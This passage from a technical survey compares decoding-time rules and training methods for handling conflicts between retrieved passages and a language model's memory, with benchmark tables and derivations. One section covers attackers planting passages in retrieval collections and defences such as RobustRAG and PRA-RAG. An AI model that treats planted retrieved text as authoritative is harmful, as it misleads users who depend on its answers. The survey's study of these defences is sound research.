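| ACD | 2.3% | 56.1% |

On NQ, COIECD's gain is less than a point, and ACD still follows most passages. A reader who saw only the CounterFact results could wrongly conclude that COIECD solves the problem and that ACD is useless for following a passage.

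Hagström and colleagues trace part of the inflation to the default CounterFact prompt, which had no instructions or examples. With a tuned prompt, all 11 models scored above 92% on the conflicting passages. A technique that shows a large gain on CounterFact may therefore only be making up for a poor prompt. The detailed results don't support the paper's claim that fine-tuning brings models close to a perfect score on CounterFact, since the fine-tuned 32B instruction-tuned model followed only 18.0% of the conflicting passages.

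DRUID tests a different skill, because the model must answer "True", "False" or "None". In about 84% of its "conflicting" examples, the evidence does not settle the claim, so the expected answer is "None". Fine-tuning made the instruction-tuned models much worse at this. The 7B model's score fell from 57.1% to 13.2% with fine-tuning, but was 57.6% with ACD.

The training data probably caused this drop. When a training passage was irrelevant, the target was the model's own answer from memory, so the model learned to answer when it should have declined. However, on DRUID, ACD lowered the same model's score on gold evidence from 87.8% to 76.2%, while fine-tuning raised it to 96.4%.

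DRUID provides almost no evidence about performance on irrelevant passages, because its test set has only about 17 of them. COIECD with the 1.5B base model is on the published list of best trade-offs because it scored perfectly on those 17.

### Was CUB a fair contest?

CUB avoids the common problem of training on the test's own dataset. Hagström and colleagues built the fine-tuning data from SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, a fact-checking dataset and a sentence-completion dataset. The result is therefore more informative about unfamiliar questions, but it may understate how much training can help an operator who has suitable examples. When Ding and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, the gain was several times larger on the dataset used for training than on others.

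The researchers did not tune all the other techniques the same way. They chose the tuned prompts and PH3's attention heads using 198 development questions from each test dataset, but chose COIECD's settings using only gold passages from NQ. If they had tuned COIECD on all three types of passage, the search would have picked settings that made the model ignore the passage, which guarantees a perfect score on the irrelevant ones. With the settings they chose for the 7B base model, every published score for COIECD was the same as for ordinary decoding. Its CUB results are therefore a weak test of what the method can do.

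ACD had no settings to tune, but it may have had another advantage, because three of CUB's seven authors, including one of its two lead authors, also designed ACD. CUB reports many unflattering results for ACD, such as the 2.3% on CounterFact, so there is no sign that these three favoured it. Still, a team with no connection to the method should repeat the comparison.

The "conflicting" label is also imprecise. Jiang and colleagues criticise existing tests for labelling conflicts without checking what each model has learned. The CounterFact questions in CUB come from facts that Pythia had memorised, but Qwen2.5-32B's base model had memorised only 78.0% of them. For the rest, the edited passage had no correct memory to contradict.

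CUB also pairs each question with a single, fairly short passage, so it doesn't test how the techniques handle several documents that disagree. It includes no reasoning models and no models newer than GPT-4.1.

### Training on two kinds of conflict

ReCon, which Ma and colleagues published in November 2026, is a version of GRPO that covers several documents at once. It is for documents that contradict each other and documents that contradict the model's memory. Ma and colleagues found that when the training data contains both kinds of conflict, the kind with the stronger learning signal dominates.

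ReCon measures that signal by averaging the size of the GRPO advantages, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. If two of five answers are correct, the average is 0.98, and if all five are wrong, it is 0. Suppose that 60% of the questions with disagreeing documents have two correct answers, that only 30% of the questions with a memory conflict do, and that every other attempt fails. The averages are then 0.59 and 0.29. ReCon treats the memory conflicts as the weaker type and practises them more:

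1. It draws questions of the weaker type from a buffer of recent cases in which every attempt failed.
2. For each question, it picks one failed attempt, looking for one in which the model was uncertain and close to the correct answer.
3. It finds a point in that attempt where uncertainty rises sharply, and samples new continuations from there.
4. It adds the new attempts to the batch before updating the model.

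The buffer matters because a low average can also mean that the model already answers everything correctly and needs no repair. The published formula for step 2 appears to have a sign error. As written, it favours the attempt furthest from the correct answer, which contradicts the accompanying explanation.

ReCon resampled in about 90% of training steps. With Qwen2.5-7B on ConflictBANK, the benchmark that supplied the training questions, it scored 82.75 F1, compared with 76.59 for plain GRPO. Extra attempts alone gave smaller gains, with scores of 77.52 when they started from scratch and 77.83 when failures were drawn without regard to type. Training on one kind of conflict and then the other did worse than plain GRPO in either order.

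### ReCon against a decoding-time rule

Ma and colleagues compared the trained models with CK-PLUG, the decoding rule that adjusts a token when the passage lowers the model's confidence. They also included three other reinforcement-learning methods. Trustworthy-Alignment rewards the model for following the passage over its memory, KCR rewards consistent reasoning when documents disagree, and Knowledgeable-R1 trains the model to use both sources.

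The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. All the trained models learned from ConflictBANK, so RAMDocs tests whether the training carries over to another benchmark.

| Method | 3B, ConflictBANK | 3B, RAMDocs | 7B, ConflictBANK | 7B, RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK-PLUG | 40.29 | 40.74 | 56.11 | 40.54 |
| GRPO | 64.97 | 44.92 | 76.59 | 53.27 |
| Trustworthy-Alignment | 55.24 | 35.11 | 75.98 | 47.64 |
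| Knowledgeable-R1 | 60.17 | 42.69 | 76.35 | 54.26 |
| KCR | 66.17 | 43.11 | 79.33 | 52.31 |
| ReCon | 71.96 | 51.78 | 82.75 | 58.74 |

For the 3B model, GRPO led CK-PLUG by about 25 points on ConflictBANK but by only 4 on RAMDocs, so most of the apparent advantage of training disappeared on unfamiliar material. The drop was smaller for the 7B model, with leads of about 20 and 13 points. Llama-3.1-8B fell in between, with leads of about 21 and 9 points.

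On RAMDocs questions where the documents conflicted with the 3B model's memory, CK-PLUG scored 39.25 and GRPO scored 36.00. CK-PLUG also beat Trustworthy-Alignment and KCR, and tied with Knowledgeable-R1. Only ReCon was clearly better, at 44.93.

The benefit of training carried over more easily between two sets of multi-step questions. GRPO training on HotpotQA beat CK-PLUG by 7 to 8 points on HotpotQA and by 7 to 10 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. The two sets contain similar kinds of questions, which may explain why the lead persisted.

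The comparison includes no unmodified model, which is a serious gap. CK-PLUG's 40.29 could be better or worse than ordinary decoding, so it is unclear how much of GRPO's lead comes from training and how much from CK-PLUG lowering the score. Ma and colleagues retrained the competing reinforcement-learning methods on the same data and described their settings, but they gave no settings for CK-PLUG, whose results depend on whether the operator sets it to favour the passage, to favour memory or to adjust automatically.

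The prompt may also have favoured the trained models. Every model had to write out its reasoning and then put the final answer between two markers. GRPO rewards a model for producing a correct answer in that format, so some of the gain could come from learning the format. CK-PLUG doesn't train the model, so it can't teach the format. It may also have altered tokens throughout the reasoning, where a change in confidence doesn't always involve a disputed fact.

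Ma and colleagues even tailored the questions to each model, based on what it could answer without documents. For memory conflicts, a model that could already answer a question was given only false documents and had to resist them, while a model that could not was given one correct document and had to follow it. This ensures that the conflicts are real, unlike in CUB. But a single score for memory conflicts mixes two opposite skills, and a method could improve one at the expense of the other.

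The combined scores also need some caution. For a given model, each kind of conflict should carry about the same weight in every method's combined score. But for the 3B model on ConflictBANK, disagreeing documents appear to carry 45% of the weight in CK-PLUG's score and 74% in GRPO's. Differences in answer length could explain some of this if the researchers pooled words across all the answers. A simple average of the scores for the two kinds cuts GRPO's lead from 25 points to 20 on ConflictBANK and from 4 to 3 on RAMDocs.

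The evidence for ReCon's lead over the other trained methods is stronger. When Ma and colleagues limited every method to eight attempts per question, ReCon still led, scoring 82.43 with the 7B model compared with 79.33 for KCR. Over three random seeds, ReCon averaged 82.60 and KCR 78.54, with standard deviations of about one point or less. ReCon's own designers ran these checks, and they used only ConflictBANK.

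### Long answers

CUB and ReCon use short answers. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) uses longer answers to compare CAD with trained models. The paper's own model, PIC-LM, is Llama-3.1-8B trained to write answers using only a supplied list of claims, short statements that make sense on their own.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from good answers paired with lists of the claims they contain. In the second, He and colleagues randomly drop claims from a list and have the model write a new answer from the rest. If the prompt contains the full list, the original answer is preferred over the new one. If the prompt contains the shortened list, the new answer is preferred, because the original now includes unsupported claims. The model then trains on these pairs with a version of DPO that adjusts for answer length.

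One test used ASQA, a set of 948 ambiguous questions that each have several correct short answers. A complete response to "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?", for example, names more than one person. For each question, He and colleagues retrieved five Wikipedia passages, broke them into claims, and measured the share of the correct answers that appeared in the response. The other two tests, Birthplace and QAMParI, ask for lists of people or things. For these, Llama-3.3-70B drafted an answer and checked its own claims, and the 8B models then wrote the final answer from the claims that passed.

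| Model | ASQA, answers found | Birthplace, precision | QAMParI, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no fix | 52.5% | 65.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with CAD | 56.2% | 63.6% | 17.5% |
| SelfCite 8B (trained) | 52.2% | 69.4% | 18.6% |
| PIC-LM 8B (trained) | 61.5% | 86.0% | 22.6% |
| Ministral 8B, no fix | 31.8% | 83.7% | 15.3% |

PIC-LM scored highest in the table on all three tests. On ASQA, it gained 9.0 points over the unmodified Llama, compared with 3.7 for CAD. But CAD scored higher on ASQA than SelfCite, which was trained to cite its sources, so training doesn't guarantee better results when it targets something other than what the test measures. On Birthplace, CAD scored slightly below the unmodified model, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

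The choice of base model could matter as much as the fix. Ministral 8B with no fix came within 3 points of PIC-LM on Birthplace, but on ASQA it scored far below every other model in the table.

The tests suited PIC-LM in two ways. It was trained on lists of claims, the format every test used, while CAD ran on a model without that training. The ASQA score also doesn't penalize extra text. Part of PIC-LM's training taught it to include every supplied claim, so it may have found more answers by repeating more of its input. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because PIC-LM's precision on QAMParI was also higher, at 25.5% compared with 11.6% for the unmodified Llama.

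Careless implementation is less likely to explain why CAD did worse, because three of CAD's six original authors, including its lead author, also worked on PIC-LM. They knew how to run CAD properly and had an interest in both methods.

### Questions about images

A training-free method also beat reinforcement learning in a study of questions about images. *CC-VQA* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and retrieved encyclopedia text to answer questions such as which family a pictured plant belongs to.

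Their method first has the model write its own answer and background knowledge as if it were another retrieved passage. The model then explains which visible features support each passage and summarises where the passages disagree. For the final answer, the method shrinks the spacing between token positions in less relevant sentences so that those sentences take up less of the model's attention. It also uses a contrastive decoding rule based on CoCoA, adjusted for how relevant the sentences are.

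The table compares it with Wiki-PRF, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to filter retrieved text.

| Test | Plain retrieval | Wiki-PRF (trained) | CC-VQA (no training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-VQA | 31.2% | 36.0% | 36.1% |
| InfoSeek | 41.8% | 42.8% | 45.1% |

On a third test, OK-VQA, CC-VQA scored 78.8% and Wiki-PRF 77.8%. The E-VQA result is a tie, since 0.1 points is about six questions. The InfoSeek lead is too large to be chance, but the two methods used different retrieved text. Hong and colleagues gave CC-VQA and the plain-retrieval baseline the top three sections from a reranker, and that baseline was within a point of Wiki-PRF, so better passages could account for part of the lead. Bias towards CC-VQA is less of a worry than usual because the same person is first author of both methods' papers.

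Contrastive decoding accounts for only a small part of CC-VQA's gain. On a sample of 10,000 InfoSeek questions, having the model reason about conflicts raised accuracy from 41.4% to 43.3%. The decoding rule added 0.8 points, and the change to token positions added another 0.9. CC-VQA needs no training, but it uses much more computation per answer. With three retrieved sections, the reasoning takes at least six extra model calls per question.

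## What happens when the retrieved passage is wrong?

Two research teams use the same false passages to test for opposite behaviour. One ConFiQA question is about the head of state of Bobby Moore's country, and its passage has been edited to give the answer "Komšić". Bi and colleagues, who built Context-DPO, count that answer as correct, while Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, count the true answer, "Charles III". Their method, Knowledgeable-R1, trains a model to answer from its own knowledge when the passage is false.

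Suppose a method changes 20 of every 100 answers from the true answer to the passage's wrong one. Its score rises by 20 points on Bi's measure, which counts the passage's answer as correct, and falls by 20 on Lin's, which counts the true answer. A method can raise both scores only by giving fewer answers that match neither the passage nor the truth. A higher ConFiQA score therefore means little unless you know which answer counts as correct.

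Either measure can be the right one, depending on whether the passage reports a real change or a hoax.

### Training a model to fall back on memory

Plain GRPO learns nothing when every sampled answer is wrong. Knowledgeable-R1 gets around this by borrowing answers from a prompt without the passage:

1. The model answers the question several times without the passage.
2. It answers several more times with the passage.
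3. The training code takes the answers from step 1 and computes how probable each would be if the passage were in the prompt.

Training can then make the model more likely to give a remembered answer when the prompt includes the passage, even if the model never gave that answer from that prompt.

Suppose the prompt contains the invented report of Argentina's fourth title. All five answers with the report are "Four". Without it, the model answers "Three" three times and "Two" twice. Knowledgeable-R1 pools all ten answers, so the mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. The advantages are

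- "Three": (1 − 0.3) / 0.46 = +1.53
- "Four" and "Two": (0 − 0.3) / 0.46 = −0.65

The positive number raises the probability of "Three" when the report is in the prompt. The method also compares the passage-based answers with one another, which gives extra weight to using a good passage. It trains the no-passage answers separately.

Because passages are often helpful, remembered answers often score worse in the comparison, and training could suppress them altogether. To prevent this, Knowledgeable-R1 also multiplies their negative advantages by a factor between 0.01 and 1. At 0.01, the −0.65 for "Two" becomes −0.0065, while the penalty for "Four" stays at full size. The factor adapts during training, but on ConFiQA it fell to 0.01 within eight steps. Fixing it at 0.01 gave an average of 56.0% on the hardest ConFiQA questions, compared with 56.4% for the adaptive factor and 48.1% with the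 penalties left at full size.

Lin and colleagues tested five passage conditions. The table gives exact match for Qwen2.5-7B, with the true answer always counted as correct.

| Passages | No passage | Plain RAG | CK-PLUG | SFT | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (average of three sets) | 28.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 74.8% | 78.3% | 77.2% |
| False, single fact | 32.3% | 11.3% | 7.9% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 29.4% |
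| False, one fact in a chain | 25.9% | 13.5% | 11.6% | 24.9% | 26.9% | 43.9% |
| False, every fact in a chain | 25.8% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 37.3% |
| Contradicting each other | 29.7% | 59.5% | 55.0% | 68.5% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| Irrelevant | 64.5% | 62.2% | 55.0% | 66.6% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| Partly relevant (average of three sets) | 16.9% | 16.4% | 17.9% | 24.7% | 24.6% | 27.0% |

The large gains are on false passages about chains of facts. With a single false fact, Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by only 3 points and still did worse than the untrained model with no passage at all. On Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 47.0% on the three false sets, against 38.8% for GRPO, but it trailed GRPO by 2 points on correct passages and by 3 on contradictory ones. (The paper's text gives the higher Llama score on contradictory passages to Knowledgeable-R1, but its results table gives it to GRPO.)

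On the chains with one false fact, the trained model scored 43.9% with the passage and 36.7% without it. The rest of each passage is true, which may account for the difference. Training also improved what the model could recall, raising its score without any passage from 25.9% to 36.7%.

CK-PLUG did worse than plain RAG in most rows, but the comparison was uneven because the prompts differed. CK-PLUG's prompt called for an immediate answer, while the prompts for plain RAG, GRPO and Knowledgeable-R1 called for reasoning first. The SFT model's prompt also called for an immediate answer, and it instructed the model to prefer its own knowledge over the retrieved passage when the two conflicted.

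Separating the questions by what the model already knew gives a fairer view of the trade-off. On chains where every fact was false, Knowledgeable-R1 correctly answered 79.6% of the questions that the untrained model could answer alone, compared with 46.5% for GRPO. When the memory was wrong and the passage right, it scored 69.1%, against 72.2% for GRPO. It was therefore much better at resisting false passages but slightly worse at using correct ones to override a wrong memory. Doubling the weight on passage-based answers in training shifted this balance, raising the score on correct passages from 75.5% to 78.0% and lowering the score on false ones from 37.3% to 32.7%.

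The mix of training passages matters more. Half the passages in the main ConFiQA runs were false. The next table shows the results on chains with one false fact when Lin and colleagues trained with a smaller share of false passages.

| False passages in training | GRPO, false passages | Knowledgeable-R1, false passages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | 43.9% |
| 25% | 20.0% | 29.3% |
| 1% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

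Lin and colleagues see the 3-point lead in the last row as evidence that the model learns when to distrust a passage, and not just how often training passages were wrong. But most of the resistance disappeared when the false passages were removed from training. The training mix seems to teach the model to expect a certain rate of wrong passages, which may not match the rate in the operator's own documents.

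### Measuring correction and resistance separately

Lin and colleagues could see both sides of the trade-off only by splitting their results afterwards. Jiang and colleagues built the split into their test, TriState-Bench, which they published in June 2026 with the decoding rule ARR. They call ARR "conflict-aware" because it can favour either source.

TriState-Bench asks each model about a fact in three different wordings, without a passage. If the model gets all three right, the fact counts as known, and if it misses all three, as unknown. Facts in between are dropped. The test then measures three things, each on 400 questions:

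- correction: the fact is unknown and the passage is right
- resistance: the fact is known and the passage is wrong
- agreement: the fact is known and the passage is right

Each cell below gives exact match with ordinary decoding, then with ARR.

| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5% → 75.0% | 4.5% → 33.3% | 64.8% → 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3% → 88.0% | 5.3% → 22.5% | 82.8% → 82.0% |
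| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% → 85.8% | 1.0% → 15.8% | 86.0% → 88.3% |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5% → 84.3% | 1.8% → 17.0% | 93.8% → 93.8% |

With ordinary decoding, a model that knows the right answer almost always gives a wrong one when the retrieved passage is false. CAD does even worse, with resistance below 1% on every model. ARR recovers at most a third of the lost correct answers. Three of the four models also lost 2 to 4 points on correction with ARR, although Jiang and colleagues describe the gain as coming without a loss there. Llama3-8B improved on all three measures, perhaps because ARR stopped some of the extra text that this model tends to copy after its answer.

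The loss of accuracy can be much larger on ordinary questions. With Qwen2.5-7B on NQ, where every passage contained the answer, ARR lowered exact match from 60.4% to 48.4%. The average over four standard tests fell only from 41.5% to 40.1%, partly because a 6-point gain on TriviaQA offset part of this loss. An operator whose passages are nearly always right would be giving up accuracy for protection they rarely need.

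### Letting the request decide

ARR infers from the logits which source to rely on. *When Context Misleads: Intent-Guided Decoding for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) introduces intent-guided decoding (IGD), in which the user's request influences that choice. IGD has a strict mode for users who want an answer from the document and a truth mode for users who want the correct answer even if the document is wrong.

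IGD combines three sets of probabilities: u(y) from the ordinary RAG prompt, c(y) from a prompt that tells the model to follow a short extract from the passage, and m(y), an average over three differently worded prompts without the passage. The score is

score(y) = log u(y) + lambda × [log c(y) − log m(y)]

A positive lambda pushes the answer towards the passage, and a negative one pushes it towards the model's memory. IGD sets lambda by starting with a fixed level of trust in the passage, 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode. It converts that level to odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the model's confidence with the passage to its confidence from memory. It then converts the result back to a probability, t, and makes lambda proportional to 2t − 1.

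If the model is equally confident with and without the passage, t stays at 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode. 2t − 1 is then +0.8 in strict mode, which pushes the answer towards the passage, and −0.4 in truth mode, which pushes it away. If the model is three times as confident with the passage, the truth-mode odds rise from 0.43 to 1.29 and t becomes 0.56, which gives a weak push towards the passage (+0.13). IGD also shrinks lambda when the two sources nearly agree or when the favoured source looks unreliable, for instance because the three memory prompts produce different answers.

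IGD first checks for clear cases. It returns the memory answer outright if the memory prompts all produce it, it is at least three times as likely per token under those prompts as the passage's answer, and the ordinary RAG prompt does not favour the passage's answer.

These are results for Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over three tests with true passages and three with false ones.

| Mode and passages | Answer counted as correct | Ordinary decoding | IGD |
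|---|---|---|---|
| Truth mode, true passages | The true one | 86.2% | 81.4% |
| Truth mode, false passages | The true one | 30.0% | 73.9% |
| Strict mode, true passages | The true one | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| Strict mode, false passages | The passage's | 82.5% | 90.1% |

The prompt for ordinary decoding contained the same instructions, so telling the model to be sceptical was not enough. IGD's gain in truth mode depends on how well the model can answer from memory. Without a passage, Qwen2.5-14B answered 81.8% of the false-passage questions correctly, and IGD recovered most of those answers. Mistral-7B answered 60.3% correctly without a passage, but only 42.6% with the false passage and IGD.

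The three memory prompts matter too, as using only one lowered Qwen2.5-14B's truth-mode score on false passages by 19 points. But they also make the method require a lot of computation, since it runs five streams as well as short preview answers. Jin, Yang and Chen compared IGD with prompting methods and a multi-agent method but not with CAD, ACD or CK-PLUG, so it is unclear how much of the gain a simpler decoding rule could achieve.

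The two trust levels are chosen rather than measured. A user who asks for the truth hasn't said how often the collection is wrong, and a trust level of 0.3 could be far too low for an edited encyclopedia.

### Why a method needs to know how often passages are right

When the passage and the model's memory disagree, the odds that the passage is right depend on how often each source is right in such disagreements (the prior) and on any evidence about which one is right this time. Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that the prior is essential. The system cannot determine it from a single question.

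Take the newer model, which answers "Three" from memory, and the invented report, which supports "Four". Assume that the model's memory is right on 80% of questions like this, that its errors are unrelated to the passages' errors, and that the two sources never make the same mistake. If 95% of the collection's passages are reliable, the possible cases have these probabilities:

- passage right, memory wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19
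- passage wrong, memory right: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04
- both wrong: 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

These probabilities add up to 0.24, the chance of a disagreement. Dividing each by 0.24 gives the first row of the table. The last column uses a scoring rule from Pham and Tran, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Under this rule, answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above one half.

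| Reliable passages | "Four" is right | "Three" is right | Neither is right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79% | 17% | 4% | Answer "Four" |
| 80% | 44% | 44% | 11% | Decline |
| 50% | 17% | 67% | 17% | Answer "Three" |

The model, question and passage are the same in every row, so the logits are too, and no rule based only on the logits can choose the best action in all three. In the first row, the system gives a false answer because this report is one of the 5% that are wrong. Following the passage is still the better policy there, since the passage is right in 79% of such disagreements.

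Pham and Tran make the same point about whole methods. If a method ignores the prior, its average score is a straight line between its score on true passages and its score on false ones:

score = r × score on true passages + (1 − r) × score on false passages

where r is the share of true passages. The best possible score for each r forms a curve that never dips below any of these lines. A method can touch the curve in one place and fall well short elsewhere. The proof assumes that collections differ only in r, so false passages must be equally convincing everywhere, which real hoaxes and outdated pages may not be.

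Their second argument concerns methods such as AdaCAD, which push harder towards the passage when the two distributions diverge. The divergence shows that the sources disagree, but it stays the same if you swap them, so by itself it gives no reason to favour either.

Real models behaved as this predicts. With false contexts, AdaCAD's average weight on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.375 when the model could answer correctly without the context and 0.367 when it couldn't. On the 267 questions it could answer without the context, adding a false one led to a wrong answer 19.9% of the time with ordinary decoding, 47.9% with CAD and 69.7% with AdaCAD. Each method was right only 11% to 13% of the time, so contrastive decoding mostly turned refusals into wrong answers. But with true contexts, AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods tested.

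#### A system with a stated prior

Pham and Tran built a system that takes the prior as an input. It prompts the model six times to write notes from memory about the facts in the context. A small trained network then estimates which notes are true, using their consistency and other signals. Next, the model takes the context and the notes as input and outputs what each source supports. Finally, a trained selector assigns each candidate answer a probability, adjusts the probabilities of the context-based answers for the stated prior, and gives no answer if no probability exceeds one half.

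The selector was trained on data in which 25% of contexts were fully correct, or odds of 1 to 3. If the operator states a prior of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the system triples the odds of every context-based answer. An answer with a probability of 40% rises to 67%, so the system gives it instead of declining.

The main test, GRACE, has 675 questions, each paired with four versions of the context: correct, missing a fact, false, and both correct and false. The contexts are lists of facts from Wikidata, not ordinary prose. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

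| Model | Ordinary decoding | Best existing method | Pham and Tran's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 22.6 | 29.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5 | 27.5 | 35.0 |

They also mixed true and false contexts in different proportions and told the system the exact proportion each time. When half the contexts were true, the system beat the best existing method by 21.3 points on Qwen and 4.4 on Llama. The lead disappeared as the share of true contexts approached 100%, where following the context is already the best policy. An operator would have to estimate this share, perhaps by checking a sample of retrieved passages by hand.

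GRACE was also the development data, so Pham and Tran wrote down their hypotheses and then ran the frozen system once on two outside tests. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain an altered fact, the Llama version scored −29.1. It beat CK-PLUG by 12.2 points, CAD by 15.7 and AdaCAD by 21.3, but lost to GenRead, which ignores the document and answers from text the model writes itself. GenRead scored −9.5, largely because it declined 62% of the questions; declining all of them would have scored 0.

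The stated prior in that test was 25%, which was too high because only about 11% of documents were unaltered. The selector was also badly overconfident outside its training data, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. With Qwen, the system tied with Astute RAG and beat the other ten existing methods by 13 to 33 points.

On the other outside test, yes-or-no questions about housing law, the Qwen version scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for ordinary decoding. The model's own answers were wrong on 60% of these questions, so its notes did more harm than good. Raising the prior to 99% increased the score only to 8.8.

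Pham and Tran claim that no earlier method keeps both a prior and separate evidence about each source. IGD, which appeared two months earlier, has both in a rough form, although its prior comes from the user's request rather than the quality of the collection.

### Passages planted on purpose

Using a prior for passage reliability means assuming that errors are accidental and occur at a steady rate. But an attacker who can add pages to a collection may target a particular question, and the collection's overall reliability is then a poor guide to the passages retrieved for that question. Some defences therefore limit the influence of any one passage.

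An early example is RobustRAG, from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The model answers from each passage separately, so a planted passage can affect only one of the answers, and the system then combines them. For multiple-choice questions, it can take a vote. For free text, it either counts keywords across the answers and has the model write a final answer from the common ones, or adds up the next-token probabilities from all the passages at each step.

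Voting guarantees that planted passages can't change the answer, provided the winner's lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and one is planted. Of the nine genuine ones, six lead to "Three", two lead to "Four" and one has no answer. The planted passage can raise "Four" to three votes at most, so "Three" wins whatever the attacker writes. If the genuine votes were five to four, the guarantee would fail because one planted passage could force a tie.

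Xiang and colleagues report how often an answer is guaranteed to stay correct when one of ten passages is planted. For multiple-choice questions, the share was 69% to 71%, depending on the model. For short free-text answers, it was 26% to 38%, compared with an accuracy of 53% to 71% without an attack. When five of the ten passages were planted, the guaranteed share fell to zero.

These figures are worst-case minimums, and RobustRAG did better against actual attacks. On recent news questions, one attack cut Mistral-7B's accuracy to 5% with ordinary RAG, while its accuracy with the keyword version of RobustRAG was 72%. The method took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. Reading passages separately also makes it harder to combine facts from several of them. Reading them in small groups helps, but then one planted passage spoils a whole group and there are fewer votes.

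*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples documents in proportion to how reliable they seem, judged for example by their search rank. Its guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Xiang and colleagues had deliberately ignored rank because attackers can manipulate it.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a comparison of vectors. It forms many small subsets of the retrieved texts, represents each subset as a vector, and finds the subset closest to the majority of the others. It then passes a weighted average of that subset's text vectors to the model. In the table, one fifth of the retrieved texts were planted, and the questions came from NQ and HotpotQA. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers that the attack changed.

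| Model and test | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, NQ | 26%, 46% | 66%, 9% | 62%, 1% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 17%, 48% | 56%, 24% | 37%, 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, NQ | 31%, 45% | 40%, 8% | 49%, 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 23%, 43% | 31%, 10% | 49%, 0% |

PRA-RAG blocked more attacks than RobustRAG in every row, but it gave fewer correct answers on Mistral-7B. It was much faster in these tests, taking about 6 seconds per question on NQ compared with 27 for RobustRAG.

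Its guarantee is weaker because it limits how far planted texts can move the averaged vector but does not ensure that the answer stays correct. The guarantee also requires more than half of the subsets to be free of planted texts. In Tan and colleagues' standard setup, eight retrieved texts form 56 subsets of three. One planted text leaves 35 of these clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers only one planted text.

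*ShieldRAG* (November 2026) instead collects candidate answers from the retrieved documents, then searches the same collection for more documents about each candidate, excluding the ones the candidate came from. The final answer draws on this second set and on what the model learned in training. An attacker would have to plant enough documents to influence both searches, which is easier on obscure subjects because the collection may hold few genuine documents about them.

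## Can the two approaches be combined?

Several systems combine the two approaches by training a small component and using it to change how a larger model answers. The simplest combination, running contrastive decoding on a model whose own weights were trained for faithfulness, appears to be untested. The two approaches are also closely related in theory, because one kind of reward training leads to the same formula as context-aware decoding (CAD).

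### The same formula from training

Let p(a) be the probability of a whole answer when the prompt contains the passage, and m(a) its probability without the passage. Suppose that training rewards answers that the passage made more likely:

reward(a) = log p(a) − log m(a)

With this reward alone, the model would learn to give whichever answer has the highest reward, however unlikely it was to begin with. A penalty for moving away from the original with-passage model prevents that. If π(a) is the trained model's probability and beta is the weight of the penalty, training maximises the average of

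reward(a) − beta × log [π(a) / p(a)]

over answers sampled from the trained model. This expression equals

−beta × log [π(a) / (p(a) × exp(reward(a) / beta))]

The average is highest when π(a) is proportional to the denominator, p(a) × exp(reward(a) / beta). Substituting the reward gives

π(a) proportional to p(a)^(1 + 1/beta) × m(a)^(−1/beta)

If alpha is 1/beta, the log of the right-hand side is (1 + alpha) × log p(a) − alpha × log m(a), which is the CAD score for a whole answer. A penalty weight of 2 corresponds to an alpha of 0.5, and a weight of 1 to an alpha of 1.

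Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, describe a training method that uses the same reward. A model that sees a worked example teaches a copy of itself, the student, that doesn't. Training penalises the student for moving away from the model without the example, so the optimum becomes m(a)^(1 − 1/beta) × p(a)^(1/beta). This is the tau scale from Jiang and colleagues, with tau equal to 1/beta. At a beta of 1, the student learns to answer as if it had seen the example. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports that scaling up the reward in this kind of training, equivalent to a tau above 1, can improve results in mathematics and coding.

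The equivalence holds only for this reward, which does not depend on whether the passage is true. Training that rewards correct answers can teach a model skills it could not get by combining its two original distributions, such as how to connect facts from several documents.

### Why CAD is only an approximation

CAD chooses one token at a time, so it can't see how a choice will affect the rest of the answer. Suppose that a question asks where a company is based and the passage says New York. The model gives "Boston" a probability of 60% with or without the passage. It starts with "New" the other 40% of the time, and then the passage matters: "York" follows with a probability of 90% with the passage and 10% without it, and "Jersey" takes the rest. With alpha at 1, the results are:

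| Answer | With passage | Without passage | CAD, token by token | CAD, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 60% | 60% | 60% | 16% |
| New York | 36% | 4% | 40% | 84% |
| New Jersey | 4% | 36% | 0% | 0% |

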